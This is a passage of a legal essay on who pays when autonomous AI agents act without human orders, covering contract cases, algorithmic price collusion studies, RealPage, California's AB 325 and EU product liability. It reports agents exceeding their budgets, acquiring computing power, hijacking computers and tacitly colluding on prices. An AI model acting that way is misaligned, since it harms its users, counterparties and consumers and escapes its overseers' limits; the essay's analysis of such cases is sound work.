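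The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the terms. The word "agent" is misleading, since the drafters thought of the program as a tool and wrote in their commentary that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it produces. They had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that later ones might learn and write their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition.

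Under this Act, the shop's owner can't escape the leases by showing that she was asleep when the agent signed them. She can still argue that they were a mistake, but the Act gives her little help. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, can sometimes undo the deal if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The Act has no matching rule for a person whose own program made the mistake.

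Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) alongside the Act, though the case was not about whether a program had made a contract. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which a British Columbia tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the two fares.

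He won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, which is a form of negligence. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. *Moffatt* is good authority that a company can't treat its software as a separate party, but weak authority that whatever an agent promises becomes a contract. A lessor could use the case if the shop agent had made false statements about the shop's finances and the owner had been careless in letting it make them.

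*Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about coins that changed hands at 250 times the market rate, deals with mistakes more directly. B2C2's programmer had set its trading program to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever it lacked market data, though the usual rate was about 0.04. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine, which ran the exchange, cut off the exchange's price data. Quoine's software then wrongly classified other traders' collateral as insufficient and sold their bitcoin for ether at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

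A party can usually escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. Two programs had made these contracts, and programs don't know things, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2 won because he had not expected that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the extreme price, and had not been trying to exploit one. He had picked that price to protect B2C2 when the market was thin.

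The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so its behaviour could stand in for the programmer's intentions. This reasoning works badly for an agent built on a language model. Nobody at the developer chose the agent's prices or suppliers, and thousands of deployers may use the same model for unrelated tasks. If one of the lessors had used an agent to approve the leases, the natural focus would be on what the person at the lessor who instructed it knew. That person would probably know nothing about the shop, and the owner's argument would fail. She would do better under the dissenting judge's test, which depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances.

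It is easier to escape a deal an agent made at an absurd price than a series of ordinary deals that add up to too much. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website mistakenly priced printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for more than a thousand of them because the buyers knew the price was wrong. The customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 could not enforce that deal either. But the lessors charged the shop ordinary rents for ordinary servers, and they could not have known from any one lease that something was wrong.

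### Can a program exceed its authority?

An employee who signs a contract without her boss's permission has exceeded her authority. Lawyers disagree about whether a program can do the same. Dickinson Wright follows the *Restatement*'s view that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and concludes that a company can't claim its agent acted on its own. On this view, a program has no authority to exceed.

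Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, expects courts to use the rules on actual and apparent authority anyway. A user's commands and permission settings would show what she had expressly allowed, and if she had regularly let the agent do similar things, that could show implied permission.

The two views usually give the same result for the leases. If the agent is an instrument, its signature counts as the owner's, and a court asks whether a reasonable lessor would have thought the shop was agreeing. If the rules on authority apply, the court asks whether a reasonable lessor would have thought the agent had permission. Suppose ten lessors each provided $60,000 of capacity. Each saw one plausible lease from a business with a working email address and an account in the shop's name, and only the agent saw the total. The owner would probably owe all $600,000.

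A single lessor that provided the whole $600,000 would find its position harder to defend, because a supplier that makes a large commitment to a tiny shop, and knows it is dealing with an AI agent, might reasonably be expected to call the owner. It can't rely on the agent's own assurance that it has permission, because apparent authority has to come from something the principal said or did.

If the lessor actually knew about the $10,000 limit, the leases should not bind the owner on either view. The lessor could probably still claim the $150,000 that its servers earned, since the owner would otherwise keep a gain made at its expense, but it would bear the other $450,000. It matters here that no human ordered the leases, because an express order from the owner would have raised the limit and made her liable for the full amount.

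When an employee exceeds her authority, both her employer and the person she dealt with can sue her, but neither can sue an AI agent. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent had let a farm on terms that its owner never authorised. The owner was not bound, but the English courts made the agent's estate compensate the tenant, because anyone who signs for another person implicitly promises that he has authority to do so. American law has a similar rule. An employee who exceeds her authority can also owe her employer damages.

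A program can't give either side this remedy. If courts let users avoid liability by saying that the agent exceeded its authority, they would adopt the part of the rule that protects the principal and drop the part that protects everyone else. A program can exceed its instructions, and the Happy Hour agent promised far more than a profitable shop could honour. But the better rule excuses the user only when the other side knew or should have known that the program was exceeding its instructions. The user chose the agent and could have limited it, while a lessor who saw nothing unusual could do neither.

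### "Solely responsible"

A user who has to honour her agent's deals will want to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but the supplier's terms of service will usually make that difficult. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. That wording doesn't distinguish between a lease the customer ordered and one the agent chose.

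In the shop example, the developer's customer is the deployer, which has its own terms with the owner. Suppose she pays $100 a month, and the deployer's terms limit any claim to twelve months' fees. After handing over the shop's earnings, she still owes the lessors $450,000. She can recover at most $1,200 of that from the deployer, which leaves her $448,800 short.

Such a limit does not always hold. An English court can strike out a business's standard terms if they are unreasonable, and it would consider whether the owner had any power to negotiate and which side could more easily have insured against the loss. American courts are less willing to strike out terms agreed between businesses, but the limit would probably not protect a deployer that had committed fraud. If the deployer had advertised that the agent never exceeds its budget, knowing this to be false, the owner could claim for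 the whole loss.

These terms do not bind outsiders. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and their vendors can't limit the rights of consumers or regulators, and that courts may closely scrutinize a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. The lessors never agreed to the deployer's terms, so they can sue the deployer for negligence regardless of what it told the shop's owner. Their main obstacle is that courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss.

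A supplier can still try to pass such a claim back to its customer. If the deployer had to pay the lessors $200,000, it might ask the owner to reimburse it, arguing that she had accepted sole responsibility. Courts tend to read a clause strictly when it would make a customer pay for the supplier's own carelessness, and the words "sole responsibility" may not be clear enough. The deployer would also recover nothing if the leases had already bankrupted her. The clause protects a developer best when its customers are rich, as a large developer's customers often are.

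This arrangement is hard to defend on the basis of who benefits, because the developer earns more when an agent does more, even when it does too much. Suppose a developer that rents out servers trained its agents to favour plans that use a lot of computing power. Fraud would be hard to prove because nobody ordered the shop agent to sign any lease, and the "solely responsible" clause might still apply. Yet the developer's choices would have contributed more to the leases than the owner's did.

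### Tracing fault through an agent's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to bring evidence like this before a court. They do not want to make the AI system a legal person. They would have judges examine how the system works in order to find out which humans were at fault, using three of its features as substitutes for the things courts normally look for in a person:

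| What a court looks for in a person | What it would examine in the system |
|---|---|
| Intent | The goals that its behaviour serves |
| Foresight | The outcomes that it predicts |
| Reasonable care | The safety features built into it |

The court would then graph its findings, with arrows showing how the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI systems influenced one another. The graph is meant to help the court divide blame among the people and companies.

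In the shop's case, the evidence on goals would show whether the agent leased servers to grow the business, as the owner had asked, or because training had given it a tendency to acquire computing power. The evidence on foresight might include a log in which the agent predicted that the rent would exceed the shop's income. If the agent didn't pass that prediction on to the owner, the deployer had a warning in its own system. On safety features, the court would ask whether the agent had any limit on what it could sign, who could set that limit, and whether the owner had switched it off.

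The third of these is the most convincing, because somebody decided whether to build the limit and the court can judge that decision directly. For the other two, Mukherjee and Chang need a reason to treat the system's prediction as evidence about a person, because an agent may predict that a shop will go bankrupt without anyone at the developer foreseeing it. The best reason available is that the person could and should have read the prediction.

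They also overstate the gaps in the law. Their main example is a user who asks for a report on market trends and whose agent creates more agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. They argue that it would be hard to hold the user liable under copyright law, because the user ordered no copying, or the developer, because its product has many lawful uses. They may be right about copyright, but for contracts, American law already establishes whom the lessors should pursue. The proposal is more useful in the second dispute, in which the owner tries to recover from the deployer and the developer.

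In real cases, the graph would need to include more people than Mukherjee and Chang list. During the Happy Hour, the agent seemed to give more weight to "trust" and "business" scores than to profit, and a customer had asked it to put those scores in its messages. At the *Journal*, a reporter forged the minutes that made everything free. In the fitness-class case, the software company had left a gap that let any user cancel anyone's place. None of these people developed, deployed or used the agent in the usual sense, but a fair division of blame would have to include them.

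The graph also doesn't assign percentages of blame. Two experts could agree on every arrow and still disagree about whether the deployer deserves 20% of the blame or 60%, and the shop's owner would have to pay for both experts. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, thinks courts can often decide fault with less analysis. She argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. An agent that signs leases worth sixty times its user's budget plainly had no working limit on what it could sign. The court would still have to decide whether the deployer failed to provide a limit or the owner failed to use it, but it may need only the settings page to do so.

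## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

In the cases so far, the fact that no human ordered the action has mostly changed how much somebody owes or who owes it. In American cartel law, it can mean nobody owes anything. Sellers who agree to keep prices high commit a crime and owe their customers triple damages. If their pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement, the customers pay just as much but may have no claim.

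Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove some kind of agreement. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and never start a price war have not agreed on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the Supreme Court described it in *Brooke Group* (1993) as "not in itself unlawful". One practical reason for tolerating it is that a court can hardly order a manager to set prices as if the station across the road did not exist, as the antitrust scholar Donald Turner pointed out in 1962.

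People who agree to fix prices are equally guilty whether they set the prices by hand or with software. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), David Topkins, who sold posters online, agreed with competitors to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, they then adopted pricing algorithms and wrote code to carry out the agreement. The software was an ordinary commercial product that collected rivals' prices and applied the seller's rules. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

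### How two programs learn not to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices with no agreement to carry out. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices that two sellers had charged in the previous period, and an action was one of 15 prices. That made 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one entry:

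new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next period)

The number α sets how much weight the program gives to new experience, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The programs started with no information about the market and had no way to communicate.

The "next period" term is what makes high prices possible. Suppose two sellers have costs of $10 a unit, would charge $12 if they competed, and are now both charging $16. At that price each sells 1,000 units a week and earns $6,000. One program tries $14:

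| Week | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Compared with staying at $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $16 | $7,200 | +$1,200 |
| 2 | $13 | $13 | $3,450 | −$2,550 |
| 3 | $14 | $14 | $4,400 | −$1,600 |
| 4 | $16 | $16 | $6,000 | $0 |

The cut pays in the first week and costs $2,950 overall. Roughly, the programs learn this in the following way:

1. At first both charge mostly random prices, which fills in the table.
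2. Each finds that after a rival's cut, holding out at $16 loses too many sales, so it responds with a low price.
3. Each also finds that its own cuts lead to these bad weeks. The value of cutting falls, and the value of staying at $16 while the rival does the same rises.
4. As the random experiments die out, both stay near $16. If something disturbs them, they fight briefly and climb back.

Calvano and colleagues checked for this pattern by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, or set them to maximize only current profit, prices fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish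 undercutting and were not merely bad at setting prices.

With two sellers, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made over competing firms. The figure was 85% in the main experiment, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The study's weakness was how slowly the programs learned. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle down, or roughly eight years if they set a price every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, but a seller would still have to wait a long time. Training the programs in advance helps only partly, because when trained programs faced new partners, the extra profit dropped to about 20% before recovering.

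### Language models need no training period

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed that obstacle by having OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in the same kind of simulated market. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw prices and its own results from up to 100 earlier periods, read its own earlier notes, and chose a price. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or retaliating. The two agents could not talk to each other.

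Prices rose above the competitive level anyway. How far they rose depended on wording in the instructions that few shopkeepers would question. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions said that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume, the agents charged less, though still more than competing firms would.

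The agents' notes suggested that they were setting prices to avoid price wars. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The effect is modest, but it shows that the notes influenced the prices.

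A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, still produced prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, against 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. That is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, though profits covered only 43% of the equivalent gap.

Language-model agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each product to supply and divided the market between them.

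Later experiments show that agents' ability to keep prices high depends heavily on the setting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long-term goals priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one agent had only short-term goals, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. Three agents priced 36% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above it, and five 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing.

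*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where high prices should be hardest to sustain, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead received summaries and revised a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods. The second design needs far fewer calls to the model, so someone might choose it just to save on model fees. The people who deploy these agents therefore affect prices a great deal, possibly without making any decision about price.

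### Would this happen in a real market?

Nobody has shown that programs that learn to keep prices high in simulations would do the same in real markets. The simulated markets are small and stable, so a price cut can only be an attempt to gain sales. A real seller may cut its price because its costs fell or its warehouse is full, and a program that punished every such cut would be in constant price wars. Real markets also have new entrants. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor come and go at random, the extra profit fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable. Real sellers also use different programs, and Keppo and colleagues found little sustained coordination between a language-model agent and a Q-learning program.

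The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which Keppo's team cites, found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to coordinate. But the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, and they could not observe what it had learned.

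The experiments may also understate the risk, because real agents can send emails. Fish and colleagues mention an Andon Labs experiment in which agents communicated to collude. Such communication might change the legal case. American contract law already lets two programs make a deal that no human has seen. If courts applied that rule to cartels, an exchange of messages in which two agents fixed a price would be an agreement between the firms that used them, and customers could sue. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would need to prove a human's intent, as they do for hacking.

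### What the customers can recover

Suppose the two sellers stay at $16 for fifty weeks and sell 100,000 units between them. Customers have paid $4 too much per unit, or $400,000 in total. Federal antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so if the sellers' managers had agreed on the price, the customers could recover $1.2 million. They could collect all of it from either seller, and that seller would have no right under federal law to make the other contribute.

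If the programs reached $16 by themselves and there was no agreement, the customers recover nothing under the Sherman Act. The sellers made a total profit of $600,000 at $16, compared with $240,000 at $12, assuming they would have sold 120,000 units at the lower price.

| | Managers agreed on $16 | Programs learned to charge $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Damages | $1.2 million | $0 |
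| Sellers' result compared with competing, before fines and legal costs | $840,000 worse | $360,000 better |

People who would have bought the other 20,000 units at $12 generally get nothing in either case, because they paid no overcharge.

Other legal routes that helped victims of self-directed agents do not help here. Unjust enrichment claims usually fail because the customers paid $16 under valid contracts. California's bar on blaming the AI does not help either, because the sellers argue that nobody broke the law, not that the program did.

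Whether these customers bear the $400,000 loss depends on whether a human agreed to something. That rule is easier to defend as a way to assign blame than as a way to allocate losses. Managers who secretly fix a price know they are cheating their customers, but a merchant who switches on a pricing agent may not, and might even have checked beforehand. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

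### RealPage and the shared program

In the largest American dispute over pricing software, the plaintiffs allege an agreement, so the case does not directly test the gap. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in 2022. They say that competing landlords fed confidential data on rents and vacancies into the same system and used its recommendations to keep rents high. If that is true, people decided to share the data and follow the recommendations, even if a program did the calculations.

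On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359,925,000. The 41 companies paying them deny wrongdoing. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report, notes that the settlements do not cover RealPage and that the litigation against it continues. The settlements therefore leave open whether using the same software amounted to a conspiracy.

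RealPage separately settled with the Department of Justice, and a judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026. The company admitted no wrongdoing but must stop using competitors' non-public data to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal data supports the theory behind this case. The support is only partial, because they restricted one seller's view of its rival's prices, while the settlement limits how the software can use competitors' private data for any landlord. Two programs that can see each other's public prices could still learn to keep those prices high.

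*Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) shows that sharing a pricing program is not enough by itself to make competitors liable. Guests of Las Vegas hotels complained that the hotels had all licensed the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests, holding that the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels. The guests had already dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another.

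### California's AB 325

*AB 325* changed California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, from 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody else to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers.

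Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes a broad definition of a common pricing algorithm, which covers any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. This seems to cover two sellers who license the same agent and let it read each other's prices, but not two sellers who each build their own program. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* cites a statement that proprietary tools remain unaffected. Yet the programs in Calvano's experiment learned to keep prices high even though they were separate.

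Even the sellers with a shared agent would break the new law only if they conspired or coerced someone. For that reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may add little in practice to what the Cartwright Act already prohibited. This is right about the conspiracy clause, but the coercion clause could reach further because it does not require competitors to agree. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) argues that the coercion clause creates legal uncertainty for companies that distribute or use pricing tools. A marketplace that bans sellers who reject its suggested price is probably coercing them, but it is less clear whether ranking them lower in search results is also coercion.

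Being able to start a case more easily may matter most to the customers who paid $16. They could get past the first attempt to dismiss their case and demand the sellers' emails and the programs' logs. They could win if they found evidence of an agreement there. But if they found only that the two programs had reacted to each other's prices, they would have no claim, after spending a lot of money on the case.

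### Europe's concerted practice

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *ICI v Commission* (1972), a case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice explained that companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement.

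*Eturas* (2016) applied the idea to software. The operator of a Lithuanian online booking system messaged travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%, then changed the system to do so. The Court held that an agency could be presumed to have taken part, and so be liable, only if it knew about the message and did nothing to distance itself, such as objecting publicly.

Learned coordination probably still falls outside the ban on concerted practices. The Court has long accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, and in the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993 it refused to treat parallel prices as proof of a concerted practice when they had another plausible explanation. Two programs that react to published prices are adapting in the same way. A court could call their price changes communication, but it would then struggle to explain why the petrol stations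 are innocent.

### Knowing and leaving it running

A narrower proposal is to make a firm liable once it knows that its program is keeping prices high by punishing undercutting and leaves it running. Some American officials have used similar language. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, then an acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), his main message was that firms cannot knowingly use an algorithm to do what they could not do by simple agreement. But Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* reports his view that prosecutors must still prove that competitors agreed.

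The Federal Trade Commission can act in more cases, because it can prohibit "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. It used this power against makers of petrol additives whose pricing practices made it easier to avoid competing. In 1984 an appeals court set aside its order, partly because the firms had legitimate business reasons for those practices and the Commission had not shown anticompetitive intent. If a manager wrote in a memo that the pricing program was punishing a rival's discounts and should continue, that might be evidence of such intent. The Commission could then order the firm to stop, though customers would not get triple damages.

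One objection is that it seems odd to punish a seller for knowingly letting a program keep prices high when he could lawfully do so himself. A petrol station owner who knows that a price cut would start a price war, for example, may lawfully keep his price up for that reason.

Turner's practical point suggests an answer. A court cannot make a manager forget his rival's prices, but it can order a firm to change what its program sees or remembers. Calvano's programs priced competitively when they had no memory, and Bichler's agents did so when given summaries. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But instructions do not work reliably. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer early profits, which in theory should make cooperation harder, prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about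 price wars more often.

It is also harder for a seller to know that its program is keeping prices high than the proposal suggests. Researchers can calculate the competitive price because they designed the market. A real seller sees the $16 price but can't look up the competitive price of $12. It could, however, repeat Calvano's test by simulating a rival's price cut and checking whether its program retaliates. The economist Joseph Harrington, who argued in 2018 that learned collusion does not violate the Sherman Act, proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with such properties, which regulators could identify by testing. Liability would then depend on what the program does rather than on what anyone at the firm knew.

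If sellers were liable only for what they actually knew, a seller would do best never to run the test. Suppose that one of the two sellers runs it after 20 weeks, sees the retaliation and changes nothing. The two sell another 60,000 units at $16, so the overcharge after the test is $240,000, or $720,000 if a legislature tripled it. A seller that never tested would owe nothing for the same 50 weeks. A rule that also covered what a seller should have known would remove that advantage, but it would be fair to a small shop only if the company that supplied the agent had run the test and told the shop the result.

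## Making developers pay: the EU product liability directive and two US bills

Under strict liability, a seller can't avoid liability by not testing its program, because it pays regardless of what it knew or how careful it was. European law has imposed strict liability on the makers of defective products since 1985, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern products that reached the market earlier.

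Two bills in the US Senate would also make developers pay for harm that no human ordered. They would cover some financial losses that the directive leaves out, but neither is law.

### Software that its maker can still update

Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Software is a product, and the preamble says this applies whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company that sells someone else's software under its own name also counts as the manufacturer.

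In the shop example, that makes the deployer a manufacturer. The company that trained the model is also liable if the model made the agent defective. Under the European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, a digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system. A model that an agent uses over the internet seems to qualify. A victim can collect the full amount from either company, and neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the victim.

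Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity. The exemption could protect a hobbyist who publishes an agent, but not the company that sells access to the model the agent uses.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. So a developer selling an agent that learns from its customers can't expect a court to judge only how the agent behaved on the day of sale.

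Manufacturers ordinarily have a defence if the defect arose after the product left their hands. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. This differs greatly from Matthias's idea of control, which depended on prediction. Under the directive, the makers of his learning lift would keep control for as long as they could send it new software, however unpredictable the lift was.

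The rules on proof are also generous to victims. Suppose the Law Commission's thoroughly tested household robot injured an infant in France instead of England, again for reasons nobody can discover. The parents' claim would go roughly like this:

1. They present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If it refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
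2. The court also presumes a defect if the parents show that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.
3. If the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the technology is so complex that the parents still face excessive difficulty, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

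The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed, either at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defence, or deny it for particular categories of product.

The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer gains nothing by not testing. A developer would also struggle to use it for an agent that acquires resources, because researchers have predicted that behaviour since 2008 and Alibaba's team has reported an example.

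Under the directive, whether a human gave the order matters less than in most of the law. Another person's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes if the product was also defective, and carrying out a harmful order might itself count as a defect. By contrast, in the California example of a $450,000 loss, a stranger could recover nothing if an insolvent user had ordered the agent to do the damage.

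### The losses that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for three types of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from any of these.

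Suppose a freelance photographer's agent starts mining cryptocurrency on her laptop, which also holds her family pictures. The processor overheats and permanently breaks the €1,500 laptop, and she loses €2,000 of work while she replaces it. She can claim €3,500. If the mining only slows the laptop down for a week and costs her the same €2,000 of work, she can claim nothing, because her loss is pure economic loss.

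Unwanted expansion usually produces losses of the second kind. The companies that leased servers to the shop have unpaid invoices, but they cannot claim under the directive because they are organisations, and neither can Hugging Face or the university whose computers were hijacked. The shop's owner and the shoppers who paid $16 for a $12 product are people, but her debt and their overpayment are not among the kinds of damage the directive lists. The directive would therefore have changed very little in the cases closest to self-directed expansion.

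Member states can't add to the list, because the directive forbids them to make its protection stricter or weaker. But victims can still claim in contract or negligence under national law, which varies by country. French law has no general rule against compensating pure economic loss. Germany's main negligence provision protects life, health, property and similar rights, but doesn't cover pure economic loss.

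The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the Commission published in 2022, would have made these national claims easier to pursue. Claimants would still have needed to rely on fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have claimed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

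### Why courts are wary of pure economic loss

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) makes the same distinction as the laptop example. Workmen cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to abandon a batch of steel in its furnace. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the spoiled metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 of profit on further batches the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on.

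American courts reach similar results under the economic loss rule. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court denied the company damages because it did not own the ship. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Court held that a manufacturer is not liable in tort when a commercial product damages only itself, so the buyer has to rely on the contract.

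One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious stopping point. In 2015 a leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. If the gas company had to compensate the businesses, it would be hard to explain why it should not also compensate their suppliers and the suppliers' landlords. California's Supreme Court ruled against the businesses in 2019.

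This reason has little force against the shop's lessors, because there are few of them and their invoices show how much they are owed. A different objection is that they chose to deal with the shop and could have asked for a deposit. A university whose computers are taken over by an agent has no chance to protect itself that way, and its loss is also easy to measure. Courts therefore have less reason to apply the rule to strangers than to trading partners.

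Under the economic loss rule, it also matters whether a human gave the order. The rule restricts claims for carelessness and defective products, whereas the law of fraud has always covered financial loss. If the shop's owner had ordered a lie about her bank balance, the lessors could claim the whole loss from her. If she was only careless, they would need an exception to the rule. American courts recognise some exceptions for careless misstatements, but these vary from state to state.

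### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would let people sue the developer of an AI system in federal court on any of four grounds:

1. The developer designed the system without reasonable care. The claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
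2. The developer failed to take reasonable care over its instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

None of these grounds requires the developer to have intended or ordered anything. The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer whose agent repeatedly leased servers would find it hard to argue that this behavior was not part of the design. For the first ground, a claimant might follow a suggestion in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* and argue that the agent should have needed human approval for high-stakes actions.

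The fourth ground may be less strict than it looks. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute's *Restatement* moved claims about bad designs to a "risk-utility" test, which weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness and is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Every copy of an agent runs on the same model, so most of its failures will be design failures. If judges follow the *Restatement* in interpreting "unreasonably dangerous", a developer that made sensible choices would often win.

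The bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which seems to avoid the economic loss rule. But only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals can sue under it, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. The drafters may have meant to let companies sue too, since the bill defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation, and its headings mention harm to businesses. As the text stands, the lessors probably couldn't sue unless they were sole traders.

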